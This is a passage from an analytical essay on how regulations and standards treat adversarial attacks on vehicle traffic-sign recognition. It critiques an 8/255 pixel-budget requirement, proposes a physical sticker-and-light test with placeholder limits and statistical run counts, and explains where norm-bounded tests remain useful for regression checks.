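| AI Act, Article 15 | All | None | None, though it names adversarial examples |
| NIST AI 100-2 | All | Describes norms, sets no limit | Describes stickers on signs, sets no test |

None of the public texts contains a budget of 8/255, so a carmaker that writes this number into a contract is following research benchmarks.

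Regulation No. 155 comes closest to covering the roadside attacker. Its annex of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a road sign manipulates the information a camera collects in much the same way. Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", and after years of published sign attacks it would be hard to call these irrelevant, even though the sticker acts on a sign rather than the car and the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components.

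The annex pairs sensor manipulation with measures against unauthorised access, which do not prevent an attack with a sticker. In such cases the manufacturer has to find another appropriate measure, and before approval it has to test that its security measures work. The regulation does not specify which test to use. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that the responsible UN working party noted a workshop's conclusion that the annex should not become a checklist, and that the regulation had its main effect through the risk assessment it requires.

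ISO/PAS 8800 concerns safety more than security. ISO's public summary says it covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and hardware faults. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reports that the full text suggests adversarial testing and robustness testing as ways to address value alignment. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that AI in cars is too varied, and changes too fast, for detailed product requirements, and asks each project to build its own argument that the system is safe. It also refers readers to an older technical report, ISO/IEC (2021), for further guidance. That report covers both the largest space of perturbations over which a network stays stable and field trials, so an engineer who follows the reference could use either kind of test.

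Another gap in the invented requirement is that nobody derived the 90% from what the car must do. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) summarises the method ISO/PAS 8800 recommends, which starts from the system's functions, a definition of its possible inputs and a safety analysis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that someone has already broken down the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and hand back control at those limits.

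The draft 24029-3 would make the norm test part of a standard. It suggests measuring adversarial robustness as the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and names PGD and the one-step attack from 2014 as ways to find the perturbations. It also defines adversarial examples as inputs with slight perturbations, which leaves out most stickers. But elsewhere the draft tells developers to start from the system's operating conditions, describe the type and intensity of each disturbance, and justify their choices and thresholds. A supplier that picked 8/255 because benchmarks use it would have followed the measurement advice without justifying the threshold as the draft advises.

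The AI Act applies to cars only indirectly. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. But the Act exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws from most of its provisions, including this article. It amends those laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes later rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is meant to supply a common vocabulary for standards and guides, so it imposes no duties.

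### The requirement in physical terms

A requirement for the roadside attacker could read as follows, with letters where no source supports a limit.

> A tester who has studied the vehicle for T weeks may put stickers or paint on a real stop or speed limit sign, or project visible or infrared light onto it, over at most A% of its face. At least J% of drivers who see the approach at driving speed must still read the sign correctly. The vehicle must stop at the line or keep to the limit on at least P% of approaches from D metres at V km/h in the listed light and weather. The tester may also place a printed object of up to B square metres beside a road where no sign applies. If at least J% of drivers do not take the object for a sign they must obey, the vehicle may brake or change speed because of it on at most Q% of approaches.

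| Part | Reason for it | What could set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers, paint and light | People beside a road can use them, and cannot set pixel values | Published attacks and reports from the field |
| T weeks of study | Attackers can try many designs in private and use the best | The carmaker's own security testers |
| A% of the face | Bigger stickers do more harm but are likelier to come down | A survey of damaged signs still in service |
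| J% of drivers | People's reading determines the right answer | A reading test that includes unaltered signs |
| D metres and V km/h | A sign recognised too late is no use | Braking distance |
| P% of approaches | A misread frame may not change how the car drives | The carmaker's hazard analysis |
| B square metres and Q% | A car that braked for every red object would pass the first paragraph | Hazard analysis, and what a person could put up unnoticed |

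Published attacks do not supply a value for A, because the researchers were only choosing what to test. To find one, a carmaker would have to survey signs in use and return later to see which ones road crews had cleaned.

J should be set by comparison with clean signs. In the user study of DiffSign's posters, one participant in ten did not accept an unaltered stop sign as real. If a reading test gave similar results, a J of 95% would disqualify even an unaltered sign.

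T matters because an attacker can screen many designs before using one, as Morgulis and colleagues did. A test with one sticker copied from an old paper would be far too easy to pass.

Simple physics gives a lower limit for D. If a car takes one second to react and then brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, the distance it needs at speed v, in metres per second, is:

D = v × 1 + v² / (2 × 3)

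This is about 20 metres at 30 km/h and about 46 metres at 50 km/h. The test has to begin further away than that, so that the car has time to recognise the sign before it must brake.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that attacks can do damage well beyond lower classification accuracy, in ways that static benchmarks rarely capture. The rewritten requirement judges the whole car for this reason. It also leaves the manufacturer free to choose a defence. A car that remembers signs, or checks the camera against a map, gets credit for doing so, whereas neither defence would change its score under the norm requirement. Regulation No. 155 suggests comparing data from different sources as a defence against manipulated sensor data.

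A supplier that makes only the classifier cannot run this test, so the carmaker has to translate it into a requirement for the classifier. The carmaker could film altered signs during real approaches and require the classifier to read each sign correctly in a certain number of frames before the car reaches its braking point. That number depends on how many correct readings the car's software needs before it accepts a sign, which the carmaker knows and the supplier may not.

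### Harder to verify and never complete

An engineer could fairly object that this requirement is much harder to check. The number of test drives gives an idea of the cost. If a car passes all of n independent approaches, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Three clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 63%. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 clean runs, and below 1% takes 299. A test that covers two kinds of sign, three speeds, three kinds of light and two kinds of alteration would have 36 combinations. At five minutes per run, testing every combination to the 10% target would take 1,044 runs and 87 hours of driving. The 1% target would take almost 900 hours, or more than 22 working weeks.

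Testing to the looser target is therefore practical for a new car model, but testing to the stricter one probably isn't, at least for every software update. Simulation could reduce the driving, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on virtual and physical testing, but someone would have to show that the simulator reproduces what the camera would record. The confidence figure also applies only to the stickers tested, and a better designer might find one that works every time.

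The results would also be less consistent, because they could vary with the weather at the test track and with who was on the panel of drivers. The norm test avoids disputes over such differences, which is an advantage in a contract.

No list of physical attacks is ever complete, which is the second half of the objection, and the first attacker to use an unlisted method may succeed. But the norm requirement is also incomplete, since it omits every sticker that exceeds its budget, and a buyer can't easily tell that from "8/255". Gaps in a list are easier to spot, because a buyer who reads "stickers, paint or projected light" can see that replacement signs are missing and ask for them.

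Carmakers can also extend a list. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, watch for new attacks and report to the authority at least once a year on whether their defences still work. The draft 24029-3 describes a similar process, in which developers collect failures from the field to find kinds of disturbance they had not thought of. A new attack on signs would become another line in the requirement. A pixel budget can't be extended in a comparable way, because a larger ε soon includes signs with a different meaning.

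### Where the norm test is still useful

The norm test is good for detecting unintended changes between software versions. Engineers run the same attack on the same images before and after each update. With 2,000 images and an accuracy near 60%, two separate samples would rarely differ by more than about 3 points by chance. Using the same images for both versions usually narrows that margin. If accuracy under attack dropped from 60% to 50%, something in the model would have changed, even if accuracy on clean signs had not, and the engineers could look for the cause before anyone drove the car.

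A rise in accuracy under PGD would also need checking, because an update can make the gradient less informative. PGD then finds fewer errors even though just as many exist. An attack that does not use gradients would help distinguish this from a real improvement.

The draft 24029-3 describes a closely related use. Developers often convert a network to less precise arithmetic, for example from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, so that it runs faster on the car's chip. Each rounding error is small, but together they can change a close decision. The draft recommends statistical tests to confirm that the converted network still meets its earlier robustness thresholds. Small perturbations suit these tests because they reveal decisions that were already close.

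A norm test can also help a carmaker compare candidate models before there is a car to drive. The 24029-2 standard allows stability comparisons only between networks that perform the same task, over the same set of inputs and with the same objective, which rules out comparing scores that two suppliers each measured on their own images. Some methods estimate the smallest perturbation that can change a network's decision. Under the draft 24029-3, developers should use these methods to rank models, not as an absolute measure of robustness.

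For all these uses, the carmaker could keep most of the original sentence and drop the 90%:

> For each software release, the supplier shall report accuracy under the agreed L∞ attack at 8/255 on the agreed images, and explain any change of more than 3 points from the previous release.

In this version, the choice of 8/255 hardly matters as long as the budget stays the same across releases and keeps the score well away from 0% and 100%, so that the score can rise or fall.
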